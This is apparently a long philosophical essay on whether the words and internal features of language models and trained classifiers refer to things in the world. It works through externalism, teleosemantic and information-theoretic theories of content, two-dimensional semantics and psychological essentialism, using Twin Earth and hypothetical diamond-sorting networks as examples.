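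The paper argues that a language model has nothing that corresponds to this. Before a model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a text about cricket as in a text about caves. Millions of people share the name "Muhammad", and the model has one encoding for all of them. The model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to do that.

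The point about numbers is right, but it applies only to the input. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* notes, a model then repeatedly updates its state for each token using the surrounding text, so "Paris" in a question about capitals and "Paris" next to "Texas" end up with different states. Those states might play the same role as Lucy's two concepts. Showing that they amount to an intention would take a further argument, but identical token numbers don't rule that out.

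One of the paper's own cases gives Koch some support. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she passes the report on without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. What she has reported depends on the first speaker's intention, not hers. The paper considers such uses rare in human conversation, but a language model might be in Sita's position all the time. However, Sita repeats one person, while a model's sentence about a bat may draw on thousands of writers who meant different things. This matters less for "water", because most of the writers used that word for the same liquid.

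*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also discusses Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's comparison of language models to photocopiers. A photocopier has no intentions, yet a copied page of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original meant. Lederman and Mahowald think a model's output can have derived meaning in a similar way, because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The paper responds with an imagined community whose language has the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so the paper concludes that models are not sensitive to meaning.

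That counts against the claim about sensitivity, but a photocopier would copy the other community's sentences just as faithfully, and the copies would have that community's meanings. Inheritance doesn't require the machine to detect what it is passing on. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a photocopier reproduces whole pages, whereas a model composes new sentences and so would have to inherit reference word by word, as Koch claims it does.

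### Whether the words refer at all

A more radical objection is that words don't refer to things in the first place. Baggio and Murphy, who raise it in *On the referential capacity of language models*, first question how many kinds of words the argument covers. Externalism suits names and natural kind terms, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or what "here" would refer to when a model outputs it. Koch avoids much of this problem by restricting his argument to names and paradigm terms, which include the words that matter for hidden structure.

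Their deeper objection is that people use words to refer, and that how a word refers depends on the speaker's mental states. Even if the surroundings help determine *what* a word refers to, the speaker's mind determines which theory of reference is true of it. They think language models lack the mental structures that connect people's language to the world.

Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors. They suggest that a model's output can be *about* electrons or Peano without referring to them, because it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This concedes a good deal on the question of hidden structure, since the answer for the model then follows from the answer for people. If a person on Earth who writes "water" is writing about H₂O, then so is the model, and a model on Twin Earth is writing about XYZ. If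 the person is writing only about a clear, drinkable liquid, as an internalist might say, then so is the model.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts inheritance but objects that it makes reference "look too thin". A historical link from a model's output to an object doesn't explain how the model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or connects the Louvre with the French one. The paper proposes that reference involves a "referential profile", a pattern of distinctions, inferences and corrections that guides the use of an expression.

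If a rich profile is supposed to be necessary for reference, Luke is an obvious counterexample, since he has almost none and still refers to Peano. But the paper describes its account as an extension of externalism, and it is clearly useful as one. When a word has several inherited referents, something has to select one on each occasion, and a profile could do that.

### Chatbots with a job to do

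The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whom Mandelkern and Linzen mention, takes a position between inheritance and its denial. He argues that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such. His argument depends on each system's function. A language model's function is to continue text, which requires information about words. It can answer that Richard I was king of England before John without representing either king, if it has registered that sentences saying so are common.

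A medical chatbot, by contrast, has to work out what is wrong with a patient. Its advice will be bad if it is wrong about the patient's skin, so it needs states that track skin and rashes. It also uses the patient's language, and on this view it can therefore share the concept "rash" without ever having seen a rash, much as the speaker who can't recognise a beech shares the concept "beech". Using an already trained text predictor to give medical advice would not be enough, because what the system represents depends on the function that shaped it.

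Current chatbots are harder to classify. Koch describes how engineers train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to give answers that people rate as helpful. The model may count as a chatbot in the relevant sense if the later stages give it the function of helping people with their rashes, but it may still be a text predictor if those stages only adjust which text it produces.

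### A model that has read nothing later than 1750

Most current models were trained on many statements that water is H₂O, and those statements might be why their word "water" refers to H₂O. To test inheritance by itself, suppose engineers train a model only on text written up to 1750, the year in which Putnam set his story. None of its authors knew that water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. A user describes a distant planet whose lakes hold a clear, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst, and asks whether it is water. The model answers yes, but the liquid is in fact XYZ.

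If Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O in 1750, it also referred to H₂O in his letters, and on Koch's account a model trained on such letters inherits that referent. The model's answer is then false, although nobody who wrote its training text could have corrected it. Deference to experts plays no part here, because no chemist of the time could have told the two liquids apart. Ostertag's attempted repair, which relied on chemists' use of pure samples, can't be used either. If the model does inherit the referent, it does so through the word's history and whatever ordinary speakers meant by it.

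Those who think meaning requires an intention will say the model made no mistake, because it made no statement. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* calls the meaning readers find in such text "ersatz", because they treat the output as if a competent speaker had produced it. On Butlin's view, a model that only continues text may represent the word "water" but does not represent the liquid.

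Now suppose that by 1750 writers on Twin Earth had produced exactly the same text as writers on Earth. Engineers there train a model in the same way, and the two models are identical. On the inheritance view, the Earth model's "water" refers to H₂O and the Twin Earth model's "water" refers to XYZ. Questioning the models couldn't reveal this difference, because they would give the same answers. Training such a model and questioning it would show what it had learned, for example whether it described water as an element. But its answers wouldn't determine what its "water" refers to, just as Luke's mistake about the proof doesn't determine who "Peano" refers to.

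The case also shows how much of the view comes from Putnam. A model can't inherit a more definite referent than its writers had. Anyone who thinks Oscar's word covered both liquids in 1750 should say the same about the model trained on his letters.

### The word and the feature that produces it

Even if the word "water" in a model's output refers to H₂O, the arguments for inheritance don't establish that the feature that produced it does too. Those arguments concern items that people pass to one another, such as words, and nobody has ever used a direction in a model's activations to communicate with someone else.

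A token number is a borderline case. Engineers keep a table that pairs each number with a piece of text, so the number for "water" is arguably the same word in another notation, as it would be in Morse code. No such table exists for features in the middle of the network. A feature might be active for "rain", "thirst" and the French "eau" as well as for "water", in which case there is no single word whose history it could inherit.

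A word and the feature behind it can also differ in a more obvious way. Suppose a model completes "Bridge over Troubled" with "Water" because of a feature that responds to the titles of well-known songs. The word may have inherited its usual referent, but the feature is about songs. Other features may well be involved when the model writes about lakes. The word has the same history in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to learn which feature is involved.

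Many externalists think that, in people, reference carries over from words to thoughts. A speaker who points at an elm and says "this is a beech" also *thinks* something false about the tree, because her concept is tied to the public word. Extending this to a model would require showing that one of its features is related to the word "water" as a person's concept is. It would be part of the evidence if suppressing the feature made the model fail to use or respond to "water" properly in many different contexts, since the feature would then at least govern the word. But the feature could do that by representing the word "water", without the model having any state that stands for the liquid.

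It is also not enough that water is among the causes of the feature, through the people who wrote about it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that effects don't in general represent their causes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* suggests that training turns the relations between words in human text into numerical relations inside a model. That may explain how the model comes to use "water" competently, but the two models from 1750 have exactly the same numerical relations. To conclude that their matching features refer to different liquids, an externalist needs to explain what makes an internal state stand for anything, and why training on text would produce a state that stands for a liquid rather than a word.

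## The view that information and function fix what a category refers to

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, even if nobody intends it. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls this natural information and explains it as a reliable correlation that holds under the relevant conditions. If a network's internal states could get their content from such correlations, they wouldn't need to inherit it from a word or have a labeller fix it.

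But correlation alone lets a state refer to far too many things, as the edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex showed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this problem. If a person's brain state usually occurs when they see a dog, but sometimes occurs when they see a horse in bad light, it correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light" than with "dog". If the state refers to "dog, or horse in bad light", then the person isn't mistaken when the horse produces it. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory that explains reference in terms of information has to exclude such readings, or no state will ever be wrong.

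The usual way to exclude them is to add function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the standard historical explanation of function. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Teleosemantics, from the Greek *telos*, "purpose", explains content in the same way. A state misrepresents when it fails to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

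### Four rules for what a state is about

In 1981, Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that a stone is a diamond only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the stone is certain to be a diamond. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske proposed a learning period to explain how error is possible. During that period, feedback shapes the system until a state occurs only when a diamond is present, and the state comes to control behaviour because it indicates diamonds. From then on, the state has the function of indicating diamonds, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it.

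This fits the diamond-trained network closely, since training is the learning period and the twinstone turns up afterwards. But Fodor objected that a lookalike would also have triggered the state during the learning period if someone had presented one, so diamonds were never the only thing the state would respond to. Wu also objects that a system needs the right causal organisation before it can acquire the function of responding to an indicator, so the learning period doesn't explain how representation begins. In a network, engineers supply that organisation, including the layers and the measure of error. Wu's point therefore bears more on how representation begins than on what a trained category refers to.

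Under Ruth Millikan's rule, what a state is about depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. The state is about the condition that had to hold in the past for that use to succeed in the way that explains why the state still exists. In a frog, a certain brain activity releases the tongue, and this kept ancestral frogs alive only when the thing in front of them was food. The activity is therefore about food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. A state can even be wrong most of the time, as when an animal flees at every rustle and there is usually no predator. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that such false alarms can be worth accepting when a single missed predator may be fatal.

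Karen Neander argued that what a sensory state is about depends on how it is produced. On her rule, the state is about a property if the system has the function of producing the state in response to that property, and the property itself must cause the response. Being small, dark and moving affects a frog's eye, but nutritional value does not. The frog's state is therefore about small, dark, moving things, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly even though the pellet isn't food. The state would be wrong if it occurred with nothing small, dark and moving there, perhaps because a nerve misfired. Neander held that the state is about the object rather than the light because the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way around.

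On Nicholas Shea's (2018) theory, a state represents a condition if carrying information about that condition helps explain how a system achieves outcomes that it reaches reliably and that evolution, learning or something similar has stabilised. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Shea's summary that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior", and objects that it ties representation too closely to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman requires only that the information enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented. That may be enough to show that a network represents something, which is Yetman's question, but it doesn't help much in settling what the network represents, on which Yetman stays neutral. The stone network's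 behaviour is as robustly related to the look of diamonds as it is to diamonds. A twinstone can help us decide between the two only if sorting it as a diamond counts as a failure, so the link to success is worth keeping here.

### Training in the place of evolution

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this family of theories to language models. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up characters and find other characters, but can never learn what things they stand for. Harnad called the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers that seem just as disconnected from the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version the vector grounding problem.

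The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for solving the grounding problem. An internal state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Language models meet the first condition fairly easily, since their training text comes from people who were interacting with the world.

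The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's first stage of training rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case therefore comes from a later stage, in which human raters compare a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. Engineers train a second model to predict the raters' rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Internal states that help the language model give true answers persist, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. A model can meet this condition and still give many false answers. They argue more cautiously that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, and a model that tracks the situation needs fewer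 parameters than one that memorises descriptions. Their example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed states that track the board.

Training may not count as selection, because it adjusts a single network a little at a time, whereas evolution selects among many competing animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that on some prominent theories, including Shea's, learning can give a state its function without any competition. That seems fair, since a state's history is meant to explain why the state persists, and training explains why a network has its parameters.

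A more serious problem is that raters reward the answers they *believe* to be true. A state could persist because it carries information about what raters approve of, with the facts mattering only so far as the raters know them. This is the disjunction problem again, with the raters' approval as a candidate content closer to the network than the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't regard it as urgent. They describe worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. Perhaps a neuroscientist can leave it vague whether a state represents an edge or the light from an edge. But a twinstone looks like a diamond without being one, so a theory that can't choose between a diamond and the look of a diamond can't settle what the stone networks' categories refer to.

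Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment of pictures shows how much depends on this choice. They consider CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, a poor candidate for reference to the world because its training doesn't supply the right sort of function. In a later post about the paper, they add that a model with image input "still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space". A stone sorter learns to match photographs with labels, which seems similar to CLIP's training. If its learning history lets it represent more than patterns in pixels, that must be because the labels depended on something beyond pixels.

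### Why information favours the appearance

Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman gives the standard definition:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise on learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. The unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. If a variable has two values, and one of them has probability *p*, its entropy is

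H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For the stones, let K be whether a stone is a diamond, S whether it has the signs of one, and F whether the network's diamond feature is active. Suppose the mineral affects the feature only through the signs. For someone who already knows S, learning K then gives no further information about F, so I(F;K|S) = 0. The information that F carries about K and S together can be divided up in two ways:

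I(F;S) + I(F;K|S) = I(F;K) + I(F;S|K)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that

I(F;K) ≤ I(F;S)

Each step in processing a signal can lose information about its source, and later steps can't restore it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

Suppose half of the stones are diamonds, the signs match the mineral 95 per cent of the time, and the feature matches the signs 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors at the two steps. The feature's information about the signs is 1 − H(0.02), or about 0.86 bits. The feature matches the mineral when both steps go right or both go wrong, with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932. Its information about the mineral is therefore 1 − H(0.068), or about 0.64 bits. If a category refers to whatever it carries the most information about, this one refers to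 the look and weight, and applying it to any twinstone that has them is correct.

A better network wouldn't help, because the inequality holds for any feature that gets its information about the mineral entirely through the signs. A chemical sensor would add a second route from K to F, and the inequality would no longer apply in this form. Without such a route, the feature can carry at most as much information about the mineral as about the appearance. The two amounts are equal in a pile of stones where everything that looks like a diamond is one and every diamond has the look, because S and K never differ there. The diamond-trained network may have learned from such a pile. So the result also depends on which stones are counted, and once twinstones are included, the feature carries more information about the appearance than about the mineral.

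### Several signs at once

The inequality treats the signs as a single variable, but a real stone has many signs, and two theories of content rely on this.

Dan Ryder's 2004 SINBAD theory ("set of interacting backpropagating dendrites") is about cells in the cerebral cortex. Dendrites are the branches through which a cell receives its inputs. Each branch receives different inputs and adjusts until its contribution agrees with those of the others. The branches can't keep agreeing unless something, such as a common cause, makes their inputs vary together, so the cell becomes tuned to the source of the correlation. On Ryder's theory, the cell represents the source that actually explains how it became tuned. If something else later activates the cell, the cell misrepresents. If two sources have both shaped one cell, its content is equivocal, much as the samples of jade made that word equivocal.

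Marius Usher's 2001 statistical theory holds that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, whatever caused it on a given occasion. A horse in bad light may set off the "dog" state, but the state carries more information about dogs than about horses, so it represents dogs and is wrong about the horse. The theory has no condition about tuning, and it needs no minimum amount of information because a concept represents whichever class ranks highest.

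A feature that combines several signs can match a mineral more closely than it matches any one of the signs. Suppose the signs are sparkle, colour and weight for size. Each matches the mineral 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the feature is active when at least two of them are present. The feature then matches the mineral when all three signs are right (probability 0.729) or exactly two are (0.243), which is 97.2 per cent of the time. It matches any one sign only 91 per cent of the time, because the other two signs both disagree with that sign in the remaining 9 per cent of cases.

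| What the feature is compared with | How often it matches | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Any single sign | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| The mineral | 97.2% | 0.82 bits |
| "At least two signs present" | 100% | 1 bit |

A feature that combines signs now tracks the mineral much more closely than it tracks any single sign. Combining the signs cancels out some of their separate errors, and those errors made a feature based on one sign a worse guide to the mineral than to the sign.

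The bottom row gives the opponent's reply. The feature is computed from the property of having at least two signs, so it matches that property perfectly. The data-processing inequality still applies if S is the whole set of signs. The property is also true of any twinstone with sparkle and the right colour. Usher could answer that only kinds of object are candidates, and that "at least two signs present" is not a kind of object. But then the mineral is selected because the candidates were restricted, and the statistics don't justify that restriction. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post makes the restriction harder to defend, because they think a model with an unusual training history might have contents that match no human concept, and a count of signs would be a modest example.

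### Breaking the tie

Ryder can give a better answer, because his condition concerns explanation rather than the amount of information. The lattice explains why sparkle, colour and weight occur together. "At least two signs present" can't explain that, since a stone has this property only because it already has the signs. Knowing the mineral is also more useful for prediction. Suppose there is a fourth sign, such as how well the stone conducts heat, which matches the mineral 90 per cent of the time independently of the others. Someone who knows the mineral will predict the new sign correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for someone who knows only whether the stone has at least two of the old signs. Even that 88 per cent is possible only because having those signs is a good guide to the mineral.

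This argument resembles Reinikainen's, that a word introduced by pointing refers to the kind whose nature explains its other properties, and it has a similar gap. It shows that the mineral is the better thing for a chemist to have a concept of, but not yet that the feature is about the mineral, when the feature computes with the signs and never needs a fourth sign. Ryder fills the gap by claiming that evolution gave cortical cells the function of tuning to sources of correlation. Nobody has given the stone sorter that function in general. The nearest case would be a network trained to predict some signs from others, like the one that predicts a stone's weight from its photograph.

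The lattice, the stone's sparkle and the pixels are all causes of the feature, so causation alone can't determine which of them the feature refers to. For the sorter itself, that has to depend on what its training or use required. On a teleological theory, the feature refers to whichever cause it has the function of carrying information about.

Suppose a factory makes drill tips from the stones the network labels "diamond", and its engineers adjust the network according to how long the tips last. Suppose also that twinstone is soft. The feature persists through this training because stones with sparkle and the right colour made tips that lasted. Sparkle doesn't make a tip last, but the lattice causes both the sparkle and the hardness that does. Without the lattice, there would be no reason for a network that responds to sparkle to succeed at picking out hard stones. Saying that the feature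 represents "at least two signs present" doesn't explain that success. On Shea's rule, this is a strong reason to say that the feature represents diamond.

A critic could object that function picks out hard stones rather than the mineral. On Millikan's rule, the frog's state is about food, whatever species of insect provides it. The factory needs hard stones, so by the same reasoning the network's category should be about hard stones, and including a hard twinstone would be no mistake. This seems to me the most serious objection to the functional approach, because usefulness rarely requires one particular hidden structure. The best answer is that the network never had access to hardness except through the mineral. The mineral's lattice links the signs the network can use to the result that kept the feature in place, and a full explanation of its success includes both. But someone who thinks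 content depends only on the consumer's needs has no reason to accept this answer.

Neander's rule leaves more room for the category to refer to the mineral than the frog example suggests. She excluded food because being nutritious doesn't cause a fly to look small and dark. The lattice does cause a diamond's sparkle, so the network could have the function of responding to the lattice by means of the sparkle. But the rule needs a stopping point. Heat and pressure deep in the Earth produced the lattice of a mined diamond, and the category shouldn't come to mean "stone formed deep in the Earth" just because that cause is more distant still. In the factory, the stopping point is clear enough. A diamond grown in a laboratory cuts as well as a mined one, so the explanation of success goes back to the lattice and no further. If a jeweller who paid only for mined stones had trained the network,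 the stopping point would have been different.

### The two sorters, and a third made by chance

The engineers in the original example scored the network against labels, so what counts as success depends on how they produced the labels. If they labelled by eye, a stone's look explains its label without any reference to the mineral. The mineral isn't needed to explain why the network did well, so the category refers to the look, and neither network is wrong about the twinstone. If they labelled by testing heat conduction, or by knowing which mine each stone came from, the photograph and the label were connected only through the mineral. The diamond-trained network's category then refers to diamond, and the network is wrong about the twinstone. The twinstone-trained network's category refers to twinstone if its labels were produced similarly, and that network is right. On this view, the two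 networks' categories refer to different things only if training was sensitive to more than appearance.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for replacing "etiological" functions, which come from a causal history such as training, with "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does to contribute to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The paper holds that forming the plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know this. It adds that interpretability researchers usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its present job, and the model's past is often irrelevant to that question.

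If one jeweller buys both stone networks to pick out diamonds, their categories now have the same referent, and both networks are wrong about the twinstone. This result suits the jeweller, but it is less clear that it settles the content of an internal feature. The feature helps to pick out diamonds both by responding to sparkle and by carrying information about the lattice, and the concrete case doesn't show how to choose between these. The approach also makes reference depend on the user, as Cappelen and Dever's does, which the appeal to natural information was supposed to avoid.

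The two approaches disagree most sharply about a system with no history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like the original, but its brain would not be a product of evolution or learning. Something similar could in principle happen with a network. Its parameters start out random, and they could happen to exactly match those of the diamond-trained network. For a network with a thousand parameters of 32 bits each, this is about as likely as calling 32,000 coin tosses correctly in a row. This third sorter would give every stone the same answer as the other two.

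On a strictly historical theory, the third sorter's category refers to nothing, so the sorter is neither wrong about the twinstone nor right about diamonds. Many people find this hard to accept of Swampman, though it is a little easier to accept of an unused file of random numbers. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts the result for a newly made Swampman, but allows its states to acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. The third sorter can't learn in that way because its parameters are frozen, but its owners can still select it. If they test the stones it picks by heat conduction and keep the network because it does well, then the explanation of why it is still in use is historical and involves the mineral. A theory such as Shea's could plausibly count this as enough for the category to start referring to diamond, even though no parameter has changed.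 On the deployment view, the category would refer to diamond earlier, as soon as someone put the network to work sorting diamonds.

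## The view that a model's internal states are enough

On the deployment view, owners can change what a category refers to by giving the network a new job, even though nothing inside it changes. Internalists doubt that this kind of reference could explain what a network does. The diamond-trained and twinstone-trained networks are identical inside, so they give the same output for any given stone, and whatever predicts one network's outputs also predicts the other's. A difference in what their categories refer to would not affect those outputs. Internalists conclude that the content that explains the networks' behaviour must be the content they share, which is narrow content.

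An externalist can object that the networks don't do the same thing. If each opens a chute to a safe, one safe fills with diamonds and the other with twinstones. But if someone swapped the networks, the safe in diamond country would still fill with diamonds and the one in twinstone country with twinstones. The local stones determine what ends up in each safe, and the networks' different histories have no effect on it.

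The same internalist point applies when there is only one referent. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but people once took them for two different bodies, so someone could get up early to see one and take no interest in the other. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege to show that two terms can have the same referent but different meanings. The fact that both thoughts were about Venus would not by itself explain why the person got up early.

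The argument from identical twins explains why a network gives a particular output, but not why a jeweller's sorting keeps succeeding. Explaining that success requires mentioning diamonds, as Shea's theory does. The argument also doesn't show that reference is internal. Chalmers holds that all mental states have both narrow and wide content. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he extends Putnam's verdict on Oscar and his double to two physically identical thinkers who deal only in language. He holds that they share the same narrow content but differ in wide content.

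### Three ways to record what a model thinks

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system, a program that uses facts about a model's computations to list its current beliefs and goals. For the diamond-trained network, an entry might read "Judgement, credence 0.97: this is a diamond", where credence is degree of belief. The twinstone-trained network performs the same computations, but if externalism is right, the same entry may be wrong for it. Chalmers suggests three ways to handle this problem.

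Researchers could give the logging program facts about the environment, such as which mineral the training stones were. But it isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and sometimes nobody knows them. For example, an interpreter in 1750 could not have written "H₂O" in Oscar's log because nobody yet knew the chemical composition of water.

They could instead record only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many interpretability purposes. Narrow content would be enough to predict which stones go down the chute. But the entries are hard to word, because the English word "diamond" has wide content of its own, and using it in the log would already favour one of the two networks.

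The third option is to use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. Chalmers expects this to lose little explanatory power. But in using a description, we can also attribute more content to a network than it has. We need a more exact account of narrow content to tell whether we do so with "the clear, hard stone common around here".

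### A rule from situations to referents

Chalmers developed such an account in other work, under the name two-dimensional semantics. The word "I" is a simple illustration of the idea. It refers to a different person whenever a different person says it, but everyone follows the same rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking. On the two-dimensional account, the narrow content of a thought is a rule of this sort, a function that takes a situation and returns a referent. If *N* is the narrow content of the thought that both Oscar and his double express with "water", then:

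*N*(Oscar's situation) = H₂O

*N*(his double's situation) = XYZ

A situation is a complete way the world could be, plus a marker for who the thinker is and what time it is. Philosophers call this a centred world. The function needs the marker because Putnam put both planets in the same universe. A complete description of that universe would include both liquids without settling which one was "around here".

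The account is two-dimensional because it has two variables, the thinker's actual situation and the possible world the thinker is describing. The table shows whether the liquid in the lakes counts as "water" for each combination.

| The thinker's own lakes contain | Describing a world with H₂O in its lakes | Describing a world with XYZ in its lakes |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | Yes | No |
| XYZ | No | Yes |

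Each row gives the wide content for one thinker. The top row is Oscar's, and in it a lake of XYZ is not a lake of water. The diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each thinker describes his own surroundings, gives the narrow content that Oscar shares with his double. "Yes" in both diagonal cells means each is right to say "there is water in the lakes" about his own surroundings.

The function's value for a situation is what the thinker would conclude, reasoning ideally, on learning that the situation was their own. If Oscar learned that the lakes and rivers around him had always contained XYZ, he would conclude that water was XYZ. The function therefore depends on how Oscar is disposed to reason, and his double has the same dispositions.

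### Meaning as relations among internal states

Piantadosi and Hill start from the relations between internal states. They defend a conceptual-role theory, on which a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. The equation *f* = *ma*, for example, relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say what force ultimately is, but they can think about it using such relations. People also understand "postage stamp" through its links to "letter", "payment" and "delivery". They could recognise a stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, because it would play the same role.

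On this theory, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what it means. They can't find this out from its training data, as a causal theorist would try to. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to which. They regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts but not others.

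They also apply the theory to water. They say that when chemists discovered that water was H₂O, people added links to "hydrogen" and "oxygen", and "even revised their reference for the term". Mandelkern and Linzen reject the similar suggestion that the word's meaning changed, because chemists discovered a fact about *water*. This seems the better description. If the reference had changed, people in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" could have been right, and chemists who later tried to correct them would have been talking about something else. But this doesn't refute the conceptual-role theory, since "water" may always have had a role that left water's composition open. Such a role would fit a two-dimensional rule well, though a model's category may not have one.

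### Two stone sorters

Suppose engineers build two new sorters. One, a detector, adds up numbers for a stone's sparkle, colour and weight, converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, and outputs "diamond" if the score passes a threshold. The other uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains patterns among the observed ones. It models stones as coming in two kinds, with a stone's kind affecting all its measurable properties. From the training stones, it estimates how common each property is in each kind. The engineers call one of the kinds "diamond", but they give the sorter no information about what makes a stone belong to that kind.

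Suppose half of all stones belong to the diamond kind, and that 97 per cent of these have the usual signs, compared with 3 per cent of other stones. The latent-variable sorter uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that a stone with the signs is a diamond:

(0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.97

The detector also gives this stone a score of 0.97. Chemists then test many of the old stones for a carbon lattice, and the engineers enter the results into both machines. The latent-variable sorter treats the test as one more measurable property. It learns that the test finds no lattice in 6 of every 10,000 stones of the diamond kind and in 9,990 of every 10,000 others. The detector has no connection between the test and its category.

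A new stone arrives with all the signs of diamond and a report that it has no carbon lattice. The detector's score stays at 0.97. If the signs and the test are independent within each kind, the other sorter's probability becomes:

(0.97 × 0.0006) / (0.97 × 0.0006 + 0.03 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The two sorters also differ in the opposite case. Diamond dust lacks the usual signs, so suppose both sorters start with an output of 0.03. A report that the dust has the lattice raises the latent-variable sorter's output to 0.97, while the detector's output stays at 0.03.

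"Whatever underlies these signs" is therefore a fair description of the latent-variable sorter's category. Suppose the engineers had trained one copy of this sorter in diamond country and another in twinstone country, and the copies were identical until the chemists' results arrived. The copy in diamond country would then learn to count a missing carbon lattice as evidence against its kind, while the copy in twinstone country would learn to count it as evidence in favour. The rule they shared would pick out diamond in one country and twinstone in the other, as Oscar's rule does with the two liquids.

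That description doesn't fit the detector. Its category is "stone with this look and weight" in both countries, and no discovery about the stones would change this. The original stone networks were not described as having anything like the second sorter's variable. If they work like the detector, neither misclassifies the twinstone, whatever their engineers meant.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.02 doesn't prove that a machine has a latent variable, however. Engineers could retrain the detector with the test result as an extra input, and a large negative weight on "no lattice" would lower the score by the same amount. The latent-variable sorter also changes its other predictions. If 90 per cent of the diamond kind conduct heat well, and only 10 per cent of other stones do, the same report lowers its estimated probability that the new stone conducts heat well from 0.88 to 0.12, whereas the retrained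 detector makes no prediction about heat.

This sorter doesn't treat any list of signs as the final test of whether a stone belongs to the kind, since a further measurement can always count against the earlier ones. "Whatever underlies these signs" therefore describes its variable better than "has most of these signs", though this remains an interpretation of how the sorter works. It is also a reply to a sceptic, who may say that the variable only summarises which properties occur together. Statisticians do use latent variables in that way, without supposing that anything real lies behind the pattern.

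### Unknown natures in human concepts

Human concepts of natural kinds may resemble the second sorter's category. In 1989, the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed a theory called psychological essentialism, which holds that people treat many kinds as having an underlying nature, or essence, that makes their members what they are. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman (2025) calls the essence a "placeholder", because people can believe there is one without knowing what it is. The theory is about people's beliefs. Gelman regards the belief as a bias, and points out that the members of a species don't share a set of identical inherent properties.

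Frank Keil tested such beliefs by telling children about doctors who dyed a raccoon black, bleached a white stripe down its back and gave it a sac of smelly fluid, so that it looked just like a skunk. Kindergartners tended to call it a skunk, while older children called it a raccoon. According to Gelman, children answer that it is a raccoon by age 7 or 8. By 4 or 5, they already believe that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine.

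Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, builds a theory of reference on these findings. A natural kind concept has a core, the belief in an unknown essence, which determines what the concept refers to. It also has a separate set of typical features that people use to recognise members. People who hear Putnam's story already know all the relevant facts about the liquid, so they classify it by the core, which is why so many of them say that XYZ isn't water. If Jylkkä is right, the verdict on Twin Earth comes from people's belief in an unknown essence, and there is no reason to extend that verdict to a machine without the belief, such as the detector.

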